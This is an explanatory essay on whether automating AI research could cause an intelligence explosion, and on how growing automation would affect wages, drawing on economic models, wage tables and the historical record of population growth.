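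Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later training and better tools for using the model. They also treat a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary ones, an assumption that Tadepalli rejects for research as a whole.

As an illustration, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, including those for a third field of AI research, and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and progress that now takes a year would take five weeks.

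But λ = 1.40 means extra researchers make one another more productive, whereas most growth models set λ at one or less. If λ were one and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years. That is still very fast, so the ratio matters more than this correction to λ.

Tadepalli's own estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. It measures the efficiency of running AI at a given level of performance, which determines how many automated researchers fit on a fixed stock of computers. Most earlier estimates used training efficiency instead. Data on running efficiency are scarce, so Tadepalli gives them half the weight and splits the rest among three estimates based on training. This gives a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency each year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold.

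The ratio of 1.07 depends heavily on these choices. One of the three training estimates counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, and using that estimate alone would give a ratio of about 0.1. Leaving it out and averaging the others gives about 1.26. If research effort includes the computing power used for experiments as well as staff, the ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.80. A case can be made for each version, but some put the ratio above one and others put it below.

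### Two estimates of the whole feedback loop

Full automation has not happened, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They then calculate how much each additional point would have to raise research productivity for the acceleration to sustain itself.

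Training efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort yields about one doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. Feedback reaches the threshold if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 percent, compounded continuously. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

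To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. The index has since risen 16 points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff report a fourfold gain in productivity, although their survey was about a different model, Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. This estimate implies feedback of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs.

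Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, if σ between people and computing power is one, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point. A lower σ would make the gain smaller.

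The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of annual efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building and improving a model. If research inputs still triple every year, a 1.5-fold gain raises the threshold to about 42 percent per point, and a tenfold gain lowers it to about 7 percent. With the lower threshold, even the rough estimate of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

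Tadepalli tests the two conditions for an explosion without full automation: AI becomes efficient fast enough, and the share of research that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli uses the ratio of 1.07 for the first condition and METR's time horizon for the second. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software rather than more computing power.

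A longer time horizon lets AI do more of the work, but how much more depends on the mix of short and long tasks in research. Tadepalli estimates this from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting estimate for capability is 3.45, above the threshold of one for self-sustaining acceleration.

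The estimate behind this apparently wide margin relies on only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would reduce the result from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. If AI handles vague, open-ended projects less well than well-defined ones of the same length, the human-only share is shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli calculates.

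To account for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different values for each input. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7 percent, and neither condition held in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

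The two papers' findings are closer than their headline results suggest. Both find that doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency (1.0 doublings in one, 1.07 in the other). They differ because they describe different stages of automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for recent years, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.56 percent to research effort, since people and experiments still provide much of it. Tadepalli's efficiency condition applies to a later stage, when AI does almost all the work, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 1 percent to research effort. Feedback could therefore be well below one today and rise to about one as automation advances. But if Whitfill and Wu's result for full-scale experiments is right, a shortage of computing power would stop it from rising that far.

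Evidence on the actual pace of progress is consistent with feedback below one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI, although Claude was already leading 26 percent of its research. The ceiling formula for partial automation suggests why. At the value of σ that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, automating 26 percent of tasks can raise total effort at most 2.2-fold, even with unlimited AI labor and staff who move freely to the remaining tasks. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.8. (Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, which the formula ignores.)

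According to the website Globaia, METR later estimated, on November 5, 2026, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Globaia adds that METR's figure for the trend in benchmark scores is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public has to take its judgment on trust more than METR would like. Some of the faster progress could come from additional staff and computing power instead of AI.

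Even if AI caused the entire doubling, that would not prove that feedback has passed the threshold. Suppose progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. A doubling spread over the 16 index points since February 2025 is only about 4 percent per point. If it came entirely with the last four points, it would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold of 15 percent. The long-run average is better documented, but whether progress is now accelerating by itself depends on the effect of the newest models.

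### Measurements that would settle the question

Better data on efficiency would help most in predicting whether an explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about this, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Laboratories could measure efficiency at several model sizes, which would also show how much of the progress would continue without larger computers.

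Cunningham and colleagues also want laboratories to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The last share can be used to estimate feedback without asking people how productive they feel. Older studies imply that one more point on the capability index is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running them gives the effect on total research effort.

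If a laboratory spends 10 percent of its research budget on AI researchers, each additional point adds 1.5 to 3 percent. It would have to spend at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold. No laboratory has published this share, though it is probably rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

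To find out whether computing power is a bottleneck, a laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that adds AI labor instead of researchers. They also suggest simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling the number of researchers might not be very informative, though. In a team that depends equally on researchers and computing power, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 47 percent at σ = 2.58, a difference managers could hardly guess reliably. With ten times as many researchers, output rises 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and 4.6-fold at σ = 2.58. AI labor would make an experiment on that scale affordable.

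Laboratories would also have to measure automation the same way as each other. The research institute Epoch AI proposes a shared list of AI research tasks, modeled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Surveys and records of AI use could then show which kinds of work AI speeds up, and outsiders could compare companies. Nearly all such information now comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET thinks better indicators would give a much clearer picture, but warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

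## Whether people keep work and wages as fewer tasks need them

The argument from precedent applies to workers as well as growth. Economists attribute people keeping their jobs through past automation to complementarity, which means that when machines do some tasks more cheaply, the tasks that still need people become more valuable. This explanation fits the past well, but it holds only while some tasks still need people, and wages can start to fall before those tasks run out.

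### How machines raised the value of human work

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the labor economist David Autor argues that machines often substitute for labor and complement it at the same time. People who count only the lost jobs miss the second effect.

Suppose that on the farm with two tasks, machines till, people harvest, and σ is one half. With two units of each task, extra harvesting adds output at a rate of 0.25 per unit. With ten times as much tilling, the rate rises to 0.83, and it approaches 1 as tilling grows without limit. The harvesters' work becomes worth up to four times as much, even though they harvest no faster than before.

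The economist James Bessen found that only one of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, according to Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 other occupations vanished because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. Even elevator operators lasted long after the automatic elevator appeared in 1900, because Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one.

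The count is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers occupations, not workers. Farming counts as surviving, even though it employs a far smaller share of workers than it once did. The count also depends on how one classifies the loss of an occupation. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) lists telegraph operators under obsolescence, although new technology ended their jobs too. Still, the count is good evidence that machines have rarely taken over every task in an occupation, and people must keep some tasks for those tasks to gain value.

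*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the same reasoning to forecasts about AI. Many forecasts measure a job's risk by adding up the tasks AI could do. The paper shows that this method overstates job losses when tasks are complements, and that labor income can rise under partial automation.

### Whether new tasks bring people back

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes how the demand for labor depends on the balance between automation, which displaces labor, and the creation of new tasks that need people, which brings it back. Without new tasks, automation would crowd people into fewer and fewer tasks.

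Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and machines do 50 of them. If machines take over ten more, *a* rises to 60 percent. If 20 new tasks then appear that only people can do, machines do 60 tasks out of 120, and *a* is back at 50 percent. Trammell and Korinek mention web developers and data scientists as recent examples of new work. They warn that forecasters who extrapolate from a fixed list of tasks may underestimate how far off full automation is, because the list keeps growing.

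New tasks help workers only if machines can't do them just as well. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new tasks require anything people didn't already do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task a person can.) Writing prompts for AI systems became a job only recently, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before. Trammell and Korinek conclude that people have a finite set of abilities, and that machines with all of them could do any new task a person could.

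This is a strong argument about what machines could do, but it leaves open how quickly they would do it. If people can learn a new task in a month and firms need a year to automate it, new tasks will still employ people for a while. But if each new task needs people for one year instead of thirty, the economy has to create new tasks thirty times as fast to keep the same number of people employed.

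### A wage that rises and then falls

Korinek and Suh calculate what happens to pay as machines take over a fixed set of tasks. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. With σ at one half and the level of technology at 1, that is

wage = (output × (1 − a) / number of workers)²

Automation raises output, which pushes the wage up. It also shrinks the human share of tasks, 1 − *a*, so the same number of people work on fewer tasks and each extra worker adds less output. The formula holds as long as an automated task gets more capital than a human task gets labor. Once automation passes that point, firms put some people on automated tasks alongside the machines, and a worker earns the same as a machine that does the same work.

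The table applies this to 100 workers, with one unit of capital able to do as much of an automated task as one worker. Without machines, the wage would be 1.

| Share automated (*a*) | Output with 1,000 units of capital | Wage | Labor's share of income | Output with 10,000 units of capital | Wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 3.3 | 91% | 396 | 3.9 | 99% |
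| 70% | 719 | 4.7 | 65% | 1,054 | 10.0 | 95% |
| 90% | 1,099 | 1.2 | 11% | 5,525 | 30.5 | 55% |
| 99% | 1,100 | 1.0 | 9% | 10,100 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 100% | 1,100 | 1.0 | 9% | 10,100 | 1.0 | 1% |

With 1,000 units of capital, the wage peaks when machines do about 70 percent of tasks. With 10,000 units, it peaks at about 90 percent and at a much higher level. An economy that accumulated capital while it automated could therefore raise wages for a long time. Going from 50 percent automation with 1,000 units to 90 percent with 10,000 would multiply the wage by nine. Full automation would then bring the wage back to 1, however much capital there was.

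Nearly all of the fall in wages happens before the last task is automated. At 99 percent automation, people still have tasks that no machine can do, but too few to keep 100 workers scarce. Korinek and Suh show that labor stops being scarce when *a* reaches capital / (capital + labor), which is 91 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. This threshold does not depend on σ, but a lower σ delays the peak in wages and makes the fall steeper. With σ at 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent.

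The wage eventually falls to the cost of the machine that can replace the worker, because no firm would pay a person more for the same work. Using one estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of hardware that matches a human brain at about $15,000. If it lasted five years and firms could buy as much of it as they wanted, replacing an office worker would cost about $3,000 a year plus electricity and interest.

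Output per worker is a poor guide to wages near this point. In the right half of the table, it almost doubles between 90 and 99 percent automation while the wage falls by 97 percent. Autor cites construction workers as an example of complementarity because cranes, excavators and nail guns help them get a staggering amount done in a day and have not devalued them. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* disputes his use of such examples and argues that at least two of his four will look badly chosen a generation from now. A crew's output per worker is an average, whereas pay depends on what one more worker would add. The two have moved together because cranes and excavators needed operators.

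### Whether human tasks run out

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over harder tasks. If there is no limit to how hard human tasks can be, some always remain for people. If there is a limit, a possibility they base on the brain's finite computing capacity, machines eventually reach it and automate every task.

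They simulate four scenarios, with σ at one half and no technical progress other than automation:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
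| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of hard ones left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The wage in these simulations starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5 under full automation, a fall of nearly two-thirds. By the end, output is growing 18 percent a year. In the burst scenario, wages recover because capital keeps accumulating after automation has slowed, until the remaining human tasks are scarce again.

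Even with a limitless supply of hard tasks, wages depend on the pace of automation. With these parameters, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18 percent a year, workers eventually earn only what a machine would earn for the same work, even though some tasks always need people.

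Jones and Tonetti put the historical pace of automation at about 1.7 percent, which would leave a wide margin. But Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that people invest 56 percent of output. If capital could grow by only 5 percent a year, as in the earlier example of an economy that invests 20 percent, wages would stop rising once the pace of automation reached 5 percent. That is about three times the historical pace, and AI could plausibly exceed it.

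Trammell and Korinek accept that wages would rise at first, but they question how low the final wage would be. Present-day data show how much people produce together with machines, but not how productive a person would be when competing with a machine at the same task. Two versions of the model can therefore fit today's data equally well and still predict very different wages after full automation. This makes the size of the wage collapse much less certain than its direction within the model.

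An average would also hide large differences between workers. Korinek and Suh extend their model by limiting how difficult a task each worker can do. Once machines pass that limit, the worker earns only what a machine earns. If the hardest tasks never run out, a shrinking group of workers who can still do them earns ever more, while everyone else's pay falls to the machine's level.

### Restrepo's floor under wages

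Pascual Restrepo, who developed the theory of new tasks with Acemoglu, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict the wage collapse. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that machines can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo has been on an economic advisory council of Anthropic since May 2025.)

In this model, the economy eventually automates every task that growth requires. People can still do these tasks, but their wage equals the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If one server can replace an accountant, the accountant earns what it costs to rent that server. Adding servers raises total output, but the accountant still earns only the rent on one server, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

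How soon it would fall depends on how far computing has to grow. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and the human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure for the brain, today's computers together match only 100,000 brains. Their capacity would have to grow about 4 million-fold before 4 billion workers supplied only 1 percent of the combined human and computer total. That is 22 doublings, which would take about 18 years if capacity doubled every ten months, the pace Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia chips.

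Yet Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything the old way, they would produce as much as they did before. A competitive economy uses workers where they add most to output, so they must add at least that much outside the zone, and their wages equal what they add.

The proof assumes that the only scarce resource workers take into the zone is their own labor. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if they also need other scarce resources, because the AI economy competes for those. He expects the damage to be limited, since AI would help expand supplies of land and energy.

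Machines are one such resource. In the earlier example, 100 workers use 1,000 units of capital and half the tasks are automated. Renting the capital takes 33 of the 364 units of output, which leaves 331 for wages, or 3.3 per worker. After full automation, each unit of capital can earn 1 elsewhere, so the same machines cost 1,000 to rent, far more than everything the zone produces. The workers could recreate their old wage only if they owned the machines, and then they would do better to leave the zone and collect 1,100 in total.

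This also explains why the two models appear to disagree. Restrepo starts from an economy without computing power, and the corresponding wage in the table is 1, the same as under full automation. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where machines have already raised wages well above that level. Both results can hold, because people may earn no less than they would have without machines and still earn much less than they do now.

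When robots improve, investors move capital out of the equipment that people use and into robots, which can lower wages. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of technology labor-depleting. If the equipment people use earns a third of the income in the human sector, technology in that sector has to improve more than half as fast as robots do for wages to rise.

Restrepo also models the path to full automation. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, total wages rise smoothly and workers move gradually to other tasks. If computers are plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay changes in jumps. When machines become able to do the last of the tasks that a group of workers can do, that group's pay always falls.

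The two papers disagree more deeply about jobs that society keeps for people. Korinek and Suh discuss priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that wages can keep growing if there are enough such jobs. Restrepo thinks people may still do hospitality work and live performance, but he doesn't expect these jobs to make wages rise.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks reserved for people are weak links that limit growth, and society keeps machines out of them even when machines would be cheaper. In Restrepo's, the economy can grow without the tasks people still do, and people keep them only because they charge less than a machine would cost. A law that reserved an essential job for people could therefore raise wages, but a preference for human waiters would not.

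In one simulation by Korinek and Suh, the government slows automation from year 14 to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

### Horses and comparative advantage

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming, and he expected machines to reduce the role of human labor in the same way. Horses had stayed in use through many earlier inventions, but that long record did not protect them from being replaced by tractors.

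Cars destroyed much of the work of blacksmiths and stable hands, as Autor notes, but those workers could learn other trades, whereas horses could do little except pull and carry. The ability to learn other trades matters less as *a* approaches 1, because those trades disappear too.

A more lasting difference between people and horses is that people can own shares in the companies that automate work, or vote to tax them, so they could have high incomes even if their labor earned little. Owners also bred fewer horses when demand fell, but nobody sets the number of people according to the demand for labor, so more of the adjustment would fall on wages.

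Trammell and Korinek add that spending on horses has not approached zero, although horses now do a much smaller share of tasks. They take this as a sign that new substitutes need not reduce total spending on an old service. This is modest comfort, because a few expensive riding horses can cost as much as many plow horses, so total spending does not measure how many horses have work.

The most common reply to the horse comparison is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which AI is to people as people are to ants. An AI system can't spend the same hour on two jobs, so it could still be worth paying people for some work.

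The principle of comparative advantage guarantees people some work, but we can infer little from it about their pay. Suppose that in an hour a computer can write 10 reports or translate 20 letters, while a person can write 1 report or translate 4 letters. The person is slower at both, but less so at translation. When there are few computers, people translate and computers write reports. As computers multiply, people can't translate enough letters, so some computers translate too.

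A computer can produce two letters in the time it takes to produce one report, so the price of a letter then settles at half a report. The person's hour is worth 2 reports, or a fifth of a computer's hour, however many computers there are. If a computer rents for $1 an hour, the person earns 20 cents an hour. Restrepo makes the general point that when one trading partner is much larger, it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

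The economic historian Gregory Clark has made the same observation about horses. There was always some wage at which they could have kept working, but it did not cover their feed. In models like these, wages fall until everyone has a job. In practice, people with savings, benefits or family support might refuse very low wages, so fewer people would work.

Trammell and Korinek offer a more hopeful comparison of humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages don't change once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though some occupations lose. By this reasoning, people would do well if machines stayed even slightly imperfect substitutes for them, because abundant machines would keep raising the value of human work. But the comparison leaves out land and other fixed resources,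 which more machines would make scarcer for everyone.

### Separate thresholds for wages and growth

A growth forecast alone is not enough to predict wages. Korinek and Suh extend their business-as-usual scenario by adding a mineral that is in fixed supply and earns 10 percent of income. In this version, some tasks always need people, and growth never explodes and eventually stops without other technical progress. Yet wages peak after about 10 years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25. The fixed supply of the mineral limits capital accumulation, so there are never enough machines to keep the remaining human work valuable.

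Explosive growth can also raise wages. When Korinek and Suh let automated research improve technology in their model, wages eventually at least match the level of technology, which grows without limit. Even if full automation first reduces wages to the cost of a machine, they later rise because both machines and workers become more productive, though labor's share of income still falls. This wage growth requires technical progress to make people more productive as well as machines. If better technology only made robots cheaper to build, it would lower the cost of replacing a worker.

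In *Data-Driven Automation*, growth explodes while wages stagnate in the long run. Machines learn each task from data that production generates. When tasks are strong complements, the economy puts more effort into the tasks that limit output, which are the ones people still do. That work generates the data machines need to take over those tasks. Stronger complementarity raises wages if machines' abilities are fixed, as Autor argues, but when machines learn from the work, it speeds up the automation of the tasks that had kept wages high.

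## What the record of partial automation can reveal about full automation

All the data on growth and wages come from economies in which people still do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023. Such data can reveal a threshold at a higher level of automation only if an economy with that threshold would already have behaved differently from one without it. In the most detailed simulation of this question, the two economies behave almost identically up to the present.

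### Three futures that fit the same past

Jones and Tonetti rank tasks from the easiest for machines to the hardest and draw a curve of how productive machines are at each task relative to people. They fit the curve to capital's share of income and the share automated in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. These four dates provide almost no information about the far end of the curve, so Jones and Tonetti simulate each of their three long-run possibilities:

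- Permanent human tasks: machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks.
- Vanishing human share: the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero without reaching it.
- Full automation: machines become cheaper than people at every task by some finite date.

| | Permanent human tasks | Vanishing human share | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income in the long run | 0% | about 36% | 100% |
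| Growth, if machines improve as in private business | eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | rises toward 19% a year | explodes |
| Growth, if all machines improve as in the computer sector | eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | explodes before 2060 | explodes before 2060 |

If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075 in all three scenarios. Jones and Tonetti call the paths "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". After that, one path leads to near-stagnation and another to infinite income.

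The paths separate so late because the economy is still far from the tasks on which they differ. At the historical pace of automation, the human share of tasks would take more than a century to fall from 19 percent to 3 percent. The difference today is also far too small to measure. To reserve the last 3 percent of tasks for people, Jones and Tonetti subtract a constant from the whole curve, which changes machines' relative productivity by less than 0.2 percent at the tasks machines were just taking over in 2023.

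If all machines improve as computers have, the paths separate within a few decades. Jones's newer slides, from May 2026, show even faster growth in this version, reaching 13 percent by 2040 instead of almost 10.

The long-run outcome also changed between drafts of the paper. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, σ was 0.5 and the index of increasing returns was 1.40, so growth exploded even with a vanishing human share. A rough formula put infinite income 178 years away. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, the index was 0.95, and growth in the same future settled at a constant rate. Both drafts draw on the same history. In the January draft, as in the March draft, income per person in the three futures looks "remarkably similar" for 75 years, so the revision changed little that anyone alive today could observe.

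### How much steady growth counts as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the favored hypothesis over its rival by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose annual growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the trends in two of the futures differ by 0.1 point for the next 50 years. If the higher-trend future is the true one, the 50 years of data would typically give a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in its favor. Someone who started with even odds would end up about 52 percent confident in it.

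If the two futures have diverged, with growth of 10 percent in one and 2 percent in the other, a single typical year of data gives a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. Nearly all the evidence that distinguishes the two futures arrives after the change has begun.

Steady growth is much better evidence about the pace of automation than about whether the last tasks can be automated. In a year when the computer version predicts 6 percent growth and the private business version predicts 2 percent, actual growth of 2 percent is about 7 times as likely under the private business version. Three such years in a row are about 400 times as likely. So if growth is still 2 percent in the mid-2030s, we can be fairly confident that machines in general are not improving the way computers did, but we will have learned almost nothing about the last tasks.

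This weakens the argument from precedent but does not support the opposite forecast. A ratio close to 1 gives people little reason to change their view on whether to expect an explosion. Even an acceleration to 2.5 or 3 percent growth would not be evidence for full automation, because it is expected in all three futures.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, but that AI had not yet grown enough to affect Jones and Tonetti's data much. That may be right, but the data can't confirm it if AI barely affected them. Bayesian Investor's forecast about robots is more useful because it can be tested within a few years.

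### When machines take over a whole task

Many individual tasks have already been fully automated. Telephone operators once connected every call by hand, and automatic switches now do it. Jones and Tonetti give the exterior painting of cars as another example in their instructions to the language model that estimated past automation.

Completed cases like these show that firms don't always stop at 98 or 99 percent, so they are a useful check on the argument that the last bit of accuracy costs too much. They also suggest that the change lasts. Jones and Tonetti assume that people never take a task back from machines, which they consider plausible over periods of a decade or more.

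But the tasks already automated are a biased sample. Machines took them over first because they were relatively easy to automate, so we can learn little from them about automating work such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia.

The effect of automating a task also depends on how many other tasks still need people. In an economy with 1,000 equally important tasks, 810 of them already automated, and σ at 0.3, automating one more raises the ceiling on output by about 0.8 percent. Automating the 999th raises the ceiling to 2.7 times its previous level, and automating the last one removes it. An economist who measured the effects of automating the 811th task perfectly still couldn't predict from them what automating the 1,000th would do.

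When only one task is automated, production also can't grow through reinvestment in machines alone. Automatic telephone exchanges connected calls without operators, but people still had to make, install and repair the equipment, so a telephone company that wanted to expand needed more labor as well as more machines.

Productivity in the computer sector grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, according to Jones and Tonetti's January slides, more than ten times the rate for private business since 1950. This is a precedent for explosive-looking growth in one part of the economy, but the growth did not spread to the rest. Both the computer industry and its customers still depended on human workers.

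### When growth sped up for thousands of years

Economic history before 1900 offers a different precedent. People were then an accumulable input, because extra food allowed more of them to survive.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) presents a simple model of how population and technology increase each other's growth. The amount of land is fixed, and every person has the same chance of inventing something. Population grows whenever income per person rises above a certain level, which brings income back down. If land accounts for one-third of production, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people at the old income. The larger population produces 3 percent more ideas, so technology improves faster and population grows faster too. The model therefore predicts that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

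Kremer compares the prediction with estimates of world population. The growth rates below are averages from each date to the next one in the full dataset, which has many more dates:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% (Black Death) |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% |
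| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 1000 and 1960, population and its growth rate both rose about 11-fold, as the model predicts, although wars and plague interrupted the trend. The fit is worse over longer periods. Between 5000 BC and 1960, population rose about 600-fold but its growth rate rose only about 60-fold.

Diminishing returns to research could explain a weaker acceleration. In a more general version of Kremer's model, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power

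1 − (land's share of production) × (1 − φ)

where φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas, as in the models of automated research. With φ = 0 and a land share of one-third, the power is two-thirds, so growth still accelerates. With φ = −2, the estimate for the modern US economy, the power is zero and growth doesn't accelerate at all. If land's share is only one-tenth, the power is 0.7 even with φ = −2.

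The models of full automation have the same threshold. With φ = −2, land and other fixed inputs must also account for about a third of production to prevent an explosion. The conditions match because people in Kremer's model play the same role as machines in a fully automated economy. Both produce everything, including ideas, and both increase in number as output grows.

The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. In Kremer's explanation, population can't adjust instantly to better technology, so income per person gradually rises, and at high incomes population growth falls. According to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year around 1970.

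Davidson (2021) argues that the same growth theory, combined with this change in birth rates, explains both the long acceleration and the last 150 years of steady growth. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, if ideas keep getting harder to find, the population must grow just to keep economic growth steady, so a model of this kind predicts no acceleration after 1880. It does predict acceleration if more output again leads to more researchers.

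Automated researchers could restore that link. A company can spend extra revenue on computers and run more AI researchers within months, whereas a baby takes decades to become a scientist. But people in the old economy also farmed, built and carried things. If machines only did research, producing more computers would still require human labor, so higher output could not increase every input the way it once did. The historical loop is therefore a precedent for automating both production and research, and it gives much less support to the claim that automating research alone would cause explosive growth.

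### How far to trust the ancient record

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) studies the growth of human society over many millennia. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that his fitted model gives a 50 percent chance that gross world product will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. Vox quotes Roodman's more modest conclusion that *if* the patterns of history continue, another economic explosion will happen, most plausibly through AI, and that it would be large but not infinite.

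That condition matters because higher output no longer leads to a larger population. Extrapolating a date from the whole record assumes that something will restore this link.

An older example shows how badly such an extrapolation can fail. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits several curves to estimates of world output from AD 1 to 1973. One of them explains 99.6 percent of the variation:

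output = 227,906 / (1987 − year)

in billions of 1990 international dollars. It matches the data well up to 1973 and becomes infinite in 1987. The paper prefers another curve for output, but a forecaster in 1973 could have found this one convincing.

The early output data are also much less independent of the population data than they look. Few records of world output exist from before the 19th century. Hanson (2000) explains that the economic historian Brad De Long filled this gap using a relation between population growth and income per person that seemed to hold from roughly 1850 to 1950. This method converts faster population growth into higher estimated income, so an acceleration in De Long's output series partly repeats the acceleration in the population data.

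The population data come largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer relied on it, and De Long used many of the same figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known alternative, also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500. De Long warns in his paper, hosted by Equitable Growth, that agreement with other authorities does not make his estimates correct.

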